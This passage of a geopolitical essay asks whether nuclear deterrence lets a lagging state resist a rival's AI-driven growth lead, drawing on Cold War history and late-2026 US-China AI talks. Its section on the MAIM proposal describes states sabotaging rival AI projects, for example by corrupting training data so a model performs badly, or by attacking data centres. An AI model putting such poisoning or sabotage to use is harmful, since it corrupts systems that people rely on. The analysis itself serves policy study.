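Robert Powell generalised this in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Bargaining can break down when power shifts so far and so fast that the rising state can't compensate its rival in advance. If the shift in the example came after five years instead of one, the leader could hand over up to 500 beforehand, which would be more than enough. An AI-driven growth lead looks troublesome by this standard because it could arrive quickly, and most of the gains would come after the leader had become strong, when it had less reason to share them.

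Nuclear weapons change the example in two ways, and both favour peace. The leader's arsenal raises the expected cost of attacking. If that cost rises from 150 to 400, the lagging state gains nothing by attacking. The lagging state's arsenal also limits how far its position can fall. If a secure deterrent guarantees it 25 a year, it can keep its 40 in the first year and 25 a year after that, for a total of 265. That is more than the 250 it would get by attacking, and it doesn't depend on the leader keeping any promise.

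The example also leaves out growth in the total benefits. If they rose from 100 to 1,000 a year and the lagging state's share fell to 10 percent, it would receive 100 a year, two and a half times what it has now. A government that cared only about living standards would then have no reason to fight. The commitment problem remains for things that growth can't increase, such as independence, territory and international rank.

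Whether a threat can stop the leader's growth therefore depends on what the lagging state thinks that growth will lead to. Suppose the leader rates stopping at −40, which makes its critical risk 40 percent, and the lagging state rates losing its independence at −80. To be at least as willing as the leader to risk war, the lagging state would have to think there was at least a 50 percent chance that the leader's growth would end the lagging state's independence. A state that trusted its deterrent would be unlikely to think so.

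### The American debate over China's bomb

In 1963 and 1964 the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme while it was still weak. President Kennedy worried that a nuclear-armed China would be much harder to contain. In July 1963 he told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action against the programme or tolerate an American attack. Khrushchev showed no interest. Officials also studied air strikes, covert sabotage and raids by Chinese Nationalist forces from Taiwan.

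Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. An attack might also only delay the programme, and the United States could not be sure it had found all the important sites. On 15 September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American strike. China tested its first bomb a month later. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium from a plant they had thought was not yet ready.

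This case suggests that governments are less ready to launch a preventive attack than the commitment problem implies. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none, yet American officials judged the risks too high. A lagging state would be attacking a stronger country that already had nuclear weapons. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

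American restraint is limited evidence of how a lagging state would act, though. Johnson's argument worked because a few Chinese bombs threatened the United States only slightly. A lagging state that expected all its submarines to be found by its rival within five years would face a much larger loss.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, propose using this fear to keep the peace. They claim that no great power will let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, and that if one tries, the others will sabotage the project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

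A rival could first spy on an AI project and then covertly sabotage it, for example by corrupting training data so that the finished AI performs badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling or power systems of data centres with cyberweapons, and then fire missiles at the buildings. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a project would be hard to protect. Burying its data centres would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

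They recommend deliberately keeping this vulnerability, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept cities vulnerable. Governments would agree to leave data centres unfortified, build them far from population centres, and state in advance which acts would provoke which responses. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and gives a rough probability for each. The first is that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (about 70 percent). The second is that China would then carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent). The third is that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent). Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that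 the standoff will work as described.

Nuclear deterrence weakens the first claim. Delaney thinks it possible that even superintelligence couldn't disarm China. If so, China would have less reason to expect to lose its independence, and so less need for sabotage. A state whose deterrent was failing would have the strongest motive to attack, but it would be the least able to deter the leading country from retaliating.

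Delaney also points out that AI progress has no obvious red line, so the leader could use salami tactics, enlarging its data centres a little at a time. But China could show where its line was through sabotage, because it would probably start with cyberattacks and leave time to negotiate. Russia might have more reason than China to try sabotage, since it has little hope of catching up in AI. China might prefer to steal American models, which requires the American projects to keep running.

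Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, considers how a state that fears sabotage can protect its AI industry. It can use defences, secrecy and spare capacity, threaten to punish attackers, or reassure its rivals. Threatening to retaliate only against the attacker's own AI industry might achieve little, because a state that is losing the race would gladly sacrifice its weaker industry to destroy the leader's. The leader would have to threaten something its rival valued more, and the rival might doubt that the leader would escalate that far over a damaged data centre.

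Mueller suggests that a state could make such a threat more believable by placing likely targets near civilians, where an attack would be more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want data centres in remote places, to keep sabotage limited enough for rivals to use. But a leading country trying to protect its growth would want sabotage to look as dangerous as possible, so it has a reason to ignore their advice.

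Mueller also expects the size and variety of the American AI industry to make it hard to attack effectively, while Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise how easy sabotage would be. Both may be right, because one enormous training project is a much easier target than a whole industry. To stop a growth lead, the lagging state would have to attack the whole industry, because the growth comes from AI running factories, laboratories and robots across the country. Inspections are supposed to spare this kind of ordinary use.

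Delaying the best AI might also reduce the leader's output less than the lagging state hoped. If that output doubled every year, a six-month delay would leave it about 30 percent lower at any later date than it would otherwise have been. If it doubled every three months, the same delay would leave it 75 percent lower. In the slower case, the lagging state would have to repeat its attacks for years to prevent a fifty-to-one lead, and each attack would give the leader another reason to retaliate.

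Nuclear weapons could stop growth more abruptly. Delaney notes that the electromagnetic pulse from a few warheads exploding high above the United States could damage power grids and set AI back by years. Such an attack would be an extraordinary gamble. A desperate government might imagine that the United States would respond with restraint, because the explosions themselves would kill few people. But the loss of power would probably kill many people later, and the United States would have suffered a nuclear attack on its whole territory, with its own nuclear forces ready to respond.

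### What the leader could offer

A very rich leader could easily afford to buy off much of this danger. The difficulty is guaranteeing that the payments would last.

Existing proposals cover how to share gains in more detail than how to enforce the sharing between rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the standoff they describe will end in a period of détente, in which countries develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision with "negotiated benefit-sharing", but they don't set out the terms. A 2020 proposal called the Windfall Clause would have AI companies promise to give away part of any profits above a set percentage of world output. Companies might agree to this while the windfall still seemed remote, but a government that wanted the money for its own country could later stop them from paying.

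The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a partial precedent. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Many of the countries without weapons have since complained that the nuclear powers kept theirs. A leading AI power might likewise share medicines and cheap energy but keep whatever gave it its advantage.

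Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a government could stop handing out AI's profits to its citizens whenever it liked, and suggest giving each citizen direct control over some computing power instead. The same reasoning applies between states. The lagging state could receive factories, robots and data centres from the leader and keep them on its own soil, where its nuclear weapons would protect them.

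Such a transfer would have to be complete enough that the lagging state could keep using what it received after a quarrel with the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose AI chips that report their location and shut down if someone moves them without permission. A lagging state that received chips like these would still depend on the leader's goodwill. It would also need to be able to make its own spare parts, and newer technology might soon make what it received obsolete. The leader would be strengthening a country that might later become a more dangerous rival.

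Mueller, by contrast, thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour, which protects the leader from paying and then being attacked anyway. The lagging state needs protection against giving up its bargaining power and then losing the payments. A sensible agreement might combine a large initial transfer with smaller regular payments, while leaving the lagging state's deterrent intact.

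The leader could also try to guarantee its own restraint. Delaney suggests that the United States could instruct its AI systems not to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build systems without this rule. China would need a way to check that the rule was real and covered every system. Delaney doubts that anything the United States did beforehand would bind it once no other country could pressure it. But if China could still retaliate, the United States would remain under pressure.

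Checking any such promise would be hard because civilian and military AI often run on the same equipment. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI systems visibly different from civilian ones, for example by requiring distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine a data centre and report only whether it was complying, which would protect its owner's secrets. Nobody has yet shown that either idea would work between countries that expect each other to cheat.

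### American and Chinese talks in late 2026

The United States and China have started talking about AI, mostly about avoiding accidents. They held their first dialogue on it in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements.

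Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences. China wants a broader process, with the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

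After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both governments meant it, they would be less likely to automate their nuclear launches. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide which operations count as major.

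Neither side has announced a plan to share the gains from AI or to limit how far one country can pull ahead. American chip policy is moving the other way. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The most advanced AI chip that China can buy under licence is still Nvidia's second-tier H200. Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own, and that it was probably many years behind.

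Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that they still have to decide what happens to their tariff truce and finalise tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each country's imports from the other, which is about 0.1 percent of American output.

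## How a nuclear state can lose out without being attacked

A lagging state could also keep its deterrent, face no attack and still lose most of its influence, as the Soviet Union did. In the late 1980s it had more nuclear warheads than any other country. Between 1989 and 1991 it lost control of Eastern Europe, its military alliance dissolved, and it broke up into fifteen states.

### How far behind the Soviet Union was

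The CIA estimated that Soviet output peaked in 1970 at 57 percent of American output. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, report that some of the agency's own economists thought this estimate far too high. In the decade before Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, the American economy grew about 1 percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. At that rate, a country would fall from 57 percent of its rival's output to about 52 percent in ten years. If the rival's economy doubled every year and the country's didn't grow, the same fall would take less than two months.

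Output figures understate the technological gap. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers and the United States made nearly 8.7 million, 170 times as many.

The military burden is even harder to measure. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, compares estimates for 1980.

| Estimate | Share of Soviet output |
|---|---|
| Budget published at the time | 2.8% |
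| Budget as Soviet officials later revised it | 7.9% |
| CIA | 15.2% |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, high estimate | 17.3% |
| Disputed Soviet document | about 27% |

The published budget left out weapons purchases and military research. The disputed document is a photocopy that an economist received unsolicited in the early 1990s. Harrison scored its authenticity at 21 out of 40, meaning it is about as likely to be genuine as not. The disagreement over military spending lasted until the end of the Cold War. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* reports that in 1989 the Soviet defence minister claimed 3 percent, Gorbachev admitted to 9, and a private American committee calculated 23 to 25.

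Brooks and Wohlforth put Soviet defense spending at 15 to 20 percent of output, at least four times the American level. That ratio looks too high, since the CIA put the shares at 14 percent for the Soviet Union and 7 percent for the United States in a mid-1980s report. A country with half its rival's output has to spend twice the share to match its rival's budget.

### Whether economic decline caused the retreat

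Brooks and Wohlforth argue that decline made the old Soviet foreign policy unaffordable. Moscow was paying for its own forces and also subsidizing Eastern Europe, which sent back goods too poorly made to sell elsewhere. From the late 1970s, Western firms increasingly shared research and spread production across countries, especially in fields with military uses such as microelectronics and aerospace. More than 90 percent of these partnerships were within Western Europe, Japan and North America, and the Soviet Union was cut off from them. Isolation had always hurt the Soviet Union, but the harm was now growing quickly, which helps explain why Gorbachev opened the economy to the West instead of closing it further.

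The timing supports this account. Soviet leaders privately ruled out invading Poland in 1980–81, years before Gorbachev took power. In October 1986 he told his colleagues that if another round of the arms race began, "we will lose it, because we are already at the limit of our capabilities". His conservative rivals, who were much less open to Western ideas, wanted to cut the costs of empire even more than he did.

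But Gorbachev began by raising military spending and escalating the war in Afghanistan. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that he turned to deep cuts only after his attempt to speed up growth had failed. English's *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* criticises them for favouring material causes and neglecting the "new thinkers", the reformers who wanted a different relationship with the West.

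Brooks and Wohlforth's own figures are consistent with leadership having played a considerable part. By the CIA's estimates, the Soviet economy was still growing by 1 to 2 percent a year from 1987 to 1989. The budget deficit rose from 2.4 percent of output in 1986 to 11 percent in 1989, and output fell by 12 percent in 1990. The worst of the crisis therefore came after the reforms had begun, and under a more cautious government the country might have stagnated for many more years. Chernyaev (1997), one of Gorbachev's advisers, wrote in his diary that Gorbachev felt he was irreversibly losing the levers of power and had no idea where the country was going.

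Decline also does little to explain why the Soviet Union split along the borders of its republics. Katz's *The Decline Of Soviet Power* quotes Gorbachev warning that ethnic tension could endanger "the destiny and integrity of our state". The Soviet Union had annexed the Baltic republics in 1940, and many people there would have wanted independence even if the country had been richer. In December 1991 more than 90 percent of Ukrainian voters voted for independence.

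The economic account therefore best explains why Moscow had to reduce its commitments abroad. It is much weaker at explaining why the retreat was so fast and peaceful, and why the Soviet Union itself did not survive.

### What nuclear weapons did for Moscow

Brooks and Wohlforth don't think nuclear weapons caused the retreat, because Soviet nuclear forces changed little in these years. But they think the weapons provided a margin of safety that made the retreat easier for many officials to accept. *Pushing and pulling* (2011) similarly argues that nuclear weapons freed the Soviet Union from the fear of invasion. Eastern Europe had been a buffer against another attack like Germany's in 1941, and a country with thousands of warheads needed that buffer less.

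Gorbachev may have felt safe because of Western intentions as much as his own missiles. The National Security Archive cites a 1986 entry in Chernyaev's diary, which says Gorbachev had realised that "nobody is going to attack us even if we disarm totally". In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Zubok describes a training exercise in which Gorbachev refused to press the button to retaliate for a simulated nuclear attack. The arsenal could still deter an attack, because no foreign government could count on him refusing in a real war.

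Nuclear weapons did not help the Soviet Union prevent its losses, because Moscow could not threaten Polish voters or Lithuanian demonstrators with a nuclear strike. Budjeryn's *Structure Amid Change* describes how Russia inherited the Soviet seat on the United Nations Security Council along with the weapons.

If a secure deterrent makes retreat safer, a leading state that wants its rival to withdraw peacefully has a reason to leave that deterrent alone. A lagging state that is becoming unsure which of its submarines are safe might fight to keep a buffer it would otherwise give up.

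### North Korea and Russia under pressure

North Korea shows that extreme poverty doesn't always bring down a regime. Soviet aid ended in 1991, and a famine later in the decade killed hundreds of thousands of people, possibly many more. The regime survived this years before its first nuclear test, so nuclear weapons can't be the reason. It kept its borders and news media closed, gave the army and the capital priority, and received food and fuel from China. Unlike the Soviet Union, it also had no empire to subsidise and wasn't trying to match American power.

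North Korea has survived, but it depends on China. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* cites China's hold over North Korean trade in coal and food as an example of non-nuclear leverage, and warns that small nuclear states could become vassals through economic obsolescence alone. "Vassal" is too strong for North Korea so far, since it has tested nuclear weapons against China's wishes and has recently found a second customer by selling arms to Russia.

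Russia has faced much broader economic pressure since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and restricted sales of chips and machinery. Russian output fell by 1 to 2 percent that year, then grew by about 4 percent in each of the next two years, largely because of war spending. Military spending reached roughly 7 percent of output in 2024, about half the share the CIA estimated for the Soviet Union. Russia also had advantages the Soviet Union lacked, including a market economy and large oil sales to China and India.

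Russia lost a good deal even though it could still fight. Finland and Sweden joined NATO, hundreds of thousands of people left Russia in 2022, and Russian industry came to rely on Chinese electronics and machine tools. Economic growth had slowed to about 1 percent by 2025. Russia's nuclear threats may have delayed some Western arms deliveries to Ukraine, but they did not get sanctions lifted or keep Finland out of NATO.

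These cases count against the idea that a poor or isolated nuclear state will soon collapse. But both states could buy what they needed from China, which was outside the group applying the pressure. If a leading country had outgrown China too, or persuaded it to cooperate, the two states might have had no comparable supplier.

### An arms race the rival cannot afford

In Harrison's simple model of exhaustion, a country's output has to cover enough investment to replace worn-out equipment, enough consumption to keep people loyal and working, and enough military spending to deter an attack. If the rival's military budget grows faster than the country's output, at some point the country can't pay for all three, and its factories decay, its people stop cooperating, or its deterrent fails.

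Harrison doubts that this explains the Soviet collapse, because Gorbachev cut the military's share and the economy collapsed anyway. The minimums are also rarely sharp. Germany, for example, tripled its war production between 1941 and 1944 while under heavy bombing.

A growth lead would make it much harder for a state to match everything the leader built. The next table shows the share of its output the state would have to spend if the leader spent 7 percent of its own.

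| Leader's output relative to its rival's | Matching the leader's spending | Countering it at a tenth of the cost | Countering it at a fiftieth of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 14% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 10 times | 70% | 7% | 1.4% |
| 50 times | 350% | 35% | 7% |

At fifty to one, the lagging state can't match the leader, so it has to find cheap countermeasures. The Soviet response to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative is an encouraging precedent. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, uses internal Soviet documents to show that in July 1985 the government approved two huge research programmes on its own missile defences and space weapons. The Soviet defence industry had used the American programme to get money for projects it already wanted.

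Two years later, the Soviet government approved a cheaper plan to defeat an American shield. Engineers proposed faster-burning engines, and missile bodies that rotated so that a laser could not heat one spot for long. They also studied giving the SS-18 missile eight second stages, so that one launch would quickly become eight targets. Most of the plan used proven technology. The Soviet Union never deployed these measures, but Podvig thinks that having these options gave its leaders the confidence to negotiate cuts in offensive weapons. He concludes that the American programme did not help to end the Cold War.

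A nuclear threat is unlikely to stop the leading state from building weapons on its own territory, but a secure arsenal lets the lagging state ignore any new weapons that don't endanger that arsenal. The lagging state's own generals and arms manufacturers may be the main obstacle to such restraint.

### Allies and skilled people drawn away

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *American Grand Strategy* (2015) argues that the West's economic success attracted countries in both the developing world and the communist bloc. A country with a fifty-to-one lead would presumably attract others more strongly, since it could offer an ally more than that ally's current income at little cost to itself.

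How much losing allies hurts the lagging state depends on what those allies contribute. Soviet allies in Eastern Europe had become expensive, so losing them saved the Soviet Union money but reduced its influence. Losing an ally that made chips or provided a large market would be much worse. If Davidson is right that larger trading blocs grow faster, each departure would also make the bloc less attractive to the remaining members.

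The lagging state could try to keep its allies by force, but occupying them is expensive. Wohlforth attributes the Soviet reluctance to use force in Poland in 1980–81, and across Central Europe in 1989, to cost. The lagging state would do better to use its arsenal to promise protection to allies that fear the leader. It could also let an ally trade with the leader, provided the ally accepts no foreign troops. A nuclear warning against foreign bases next to its border might be credible, but a threat of war over a trade agreement would not.

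Skilled people can leave one at a time, which gives the lagging state even weaker grounds for a threat. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 after more than two and a half million people had left. The wall kept workers in, but a country that closes itself off also loses foreign contacts and techniques. AI could reduce the damage if the lagging state had its own models to do some of the missing engineers' work. If it didn't have such models, emigration would take away the people best able to build them.

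### Dependence on the leader's technology

Being cut off from Western technology hurt the Soviet Union. A lagging state could avoid this by buying the leader's AI and robots, but that would give the leader a way to hurt it.

Suppose imported machines would raise a nuclear state's output from 100 to 300. If the leading country later cut off software and spare parts, output would fall to 60, because the old factories would have closed. A government that cared only about average output should accept the machines unless it thought the chance of a cut-off was above 83 percent (the gain of 200 divided by the possible loss of 240). It could therefore be sensible for the state to depend on a country it strongly distrusted. The leading country could then demand almost any concession that the state valued at less than 240 of output.

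The lagging state could limit this leverage by keeping some old factories open, storing spare parts, running copies of AI models on its own chips and buying from two competing suppliers. Its safest course would be to keep foreign technology out of its nuclear command networks altogether.

As with export controls, a nuclear threat would be hard to believe unless the cut-off was likely to cause famine or bring down the government. The leading country could avoid that danger by restricting only the newest machines or letting service worsen gradually.

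### Elites and publics who prefer the leader's system

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners, including the defence minister, tried to seize power and save the union. They failed within three days, after some soldiers refused to act against the crowds in Moscow. The country's nuclear weapons did not help them, because they needed to control their own citizens and troops.

A growth lead could put similar pressure on a lagging state if its citizens saw people in the leading state living many times better. Officials might also doubt the system, or hope for a more comfortable life under a different one. The government could respond by reforming the economy and copying what worked abroad. It could also hide the contrast, as North Korea does, or appeal to national pride, as Russia does. AI surveillance might make repression cheaper and leave rulers needing fewer loyal soldiers and police.

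Nuclear weapons help a state's rulers mainly by discouraging foreign governments from intervening openly, as NATO did in Libya. They also give the leading country a reason to fear a sudden collapse, since nobody could be sure who would end up with the warheads. In August 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism", and later that year Congress approved money to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. A failing nuclear state may therefore get more help than a failing state without an arsenal. But the American money went towards securing the weapons, and the Soviet Union still dissolved that December.
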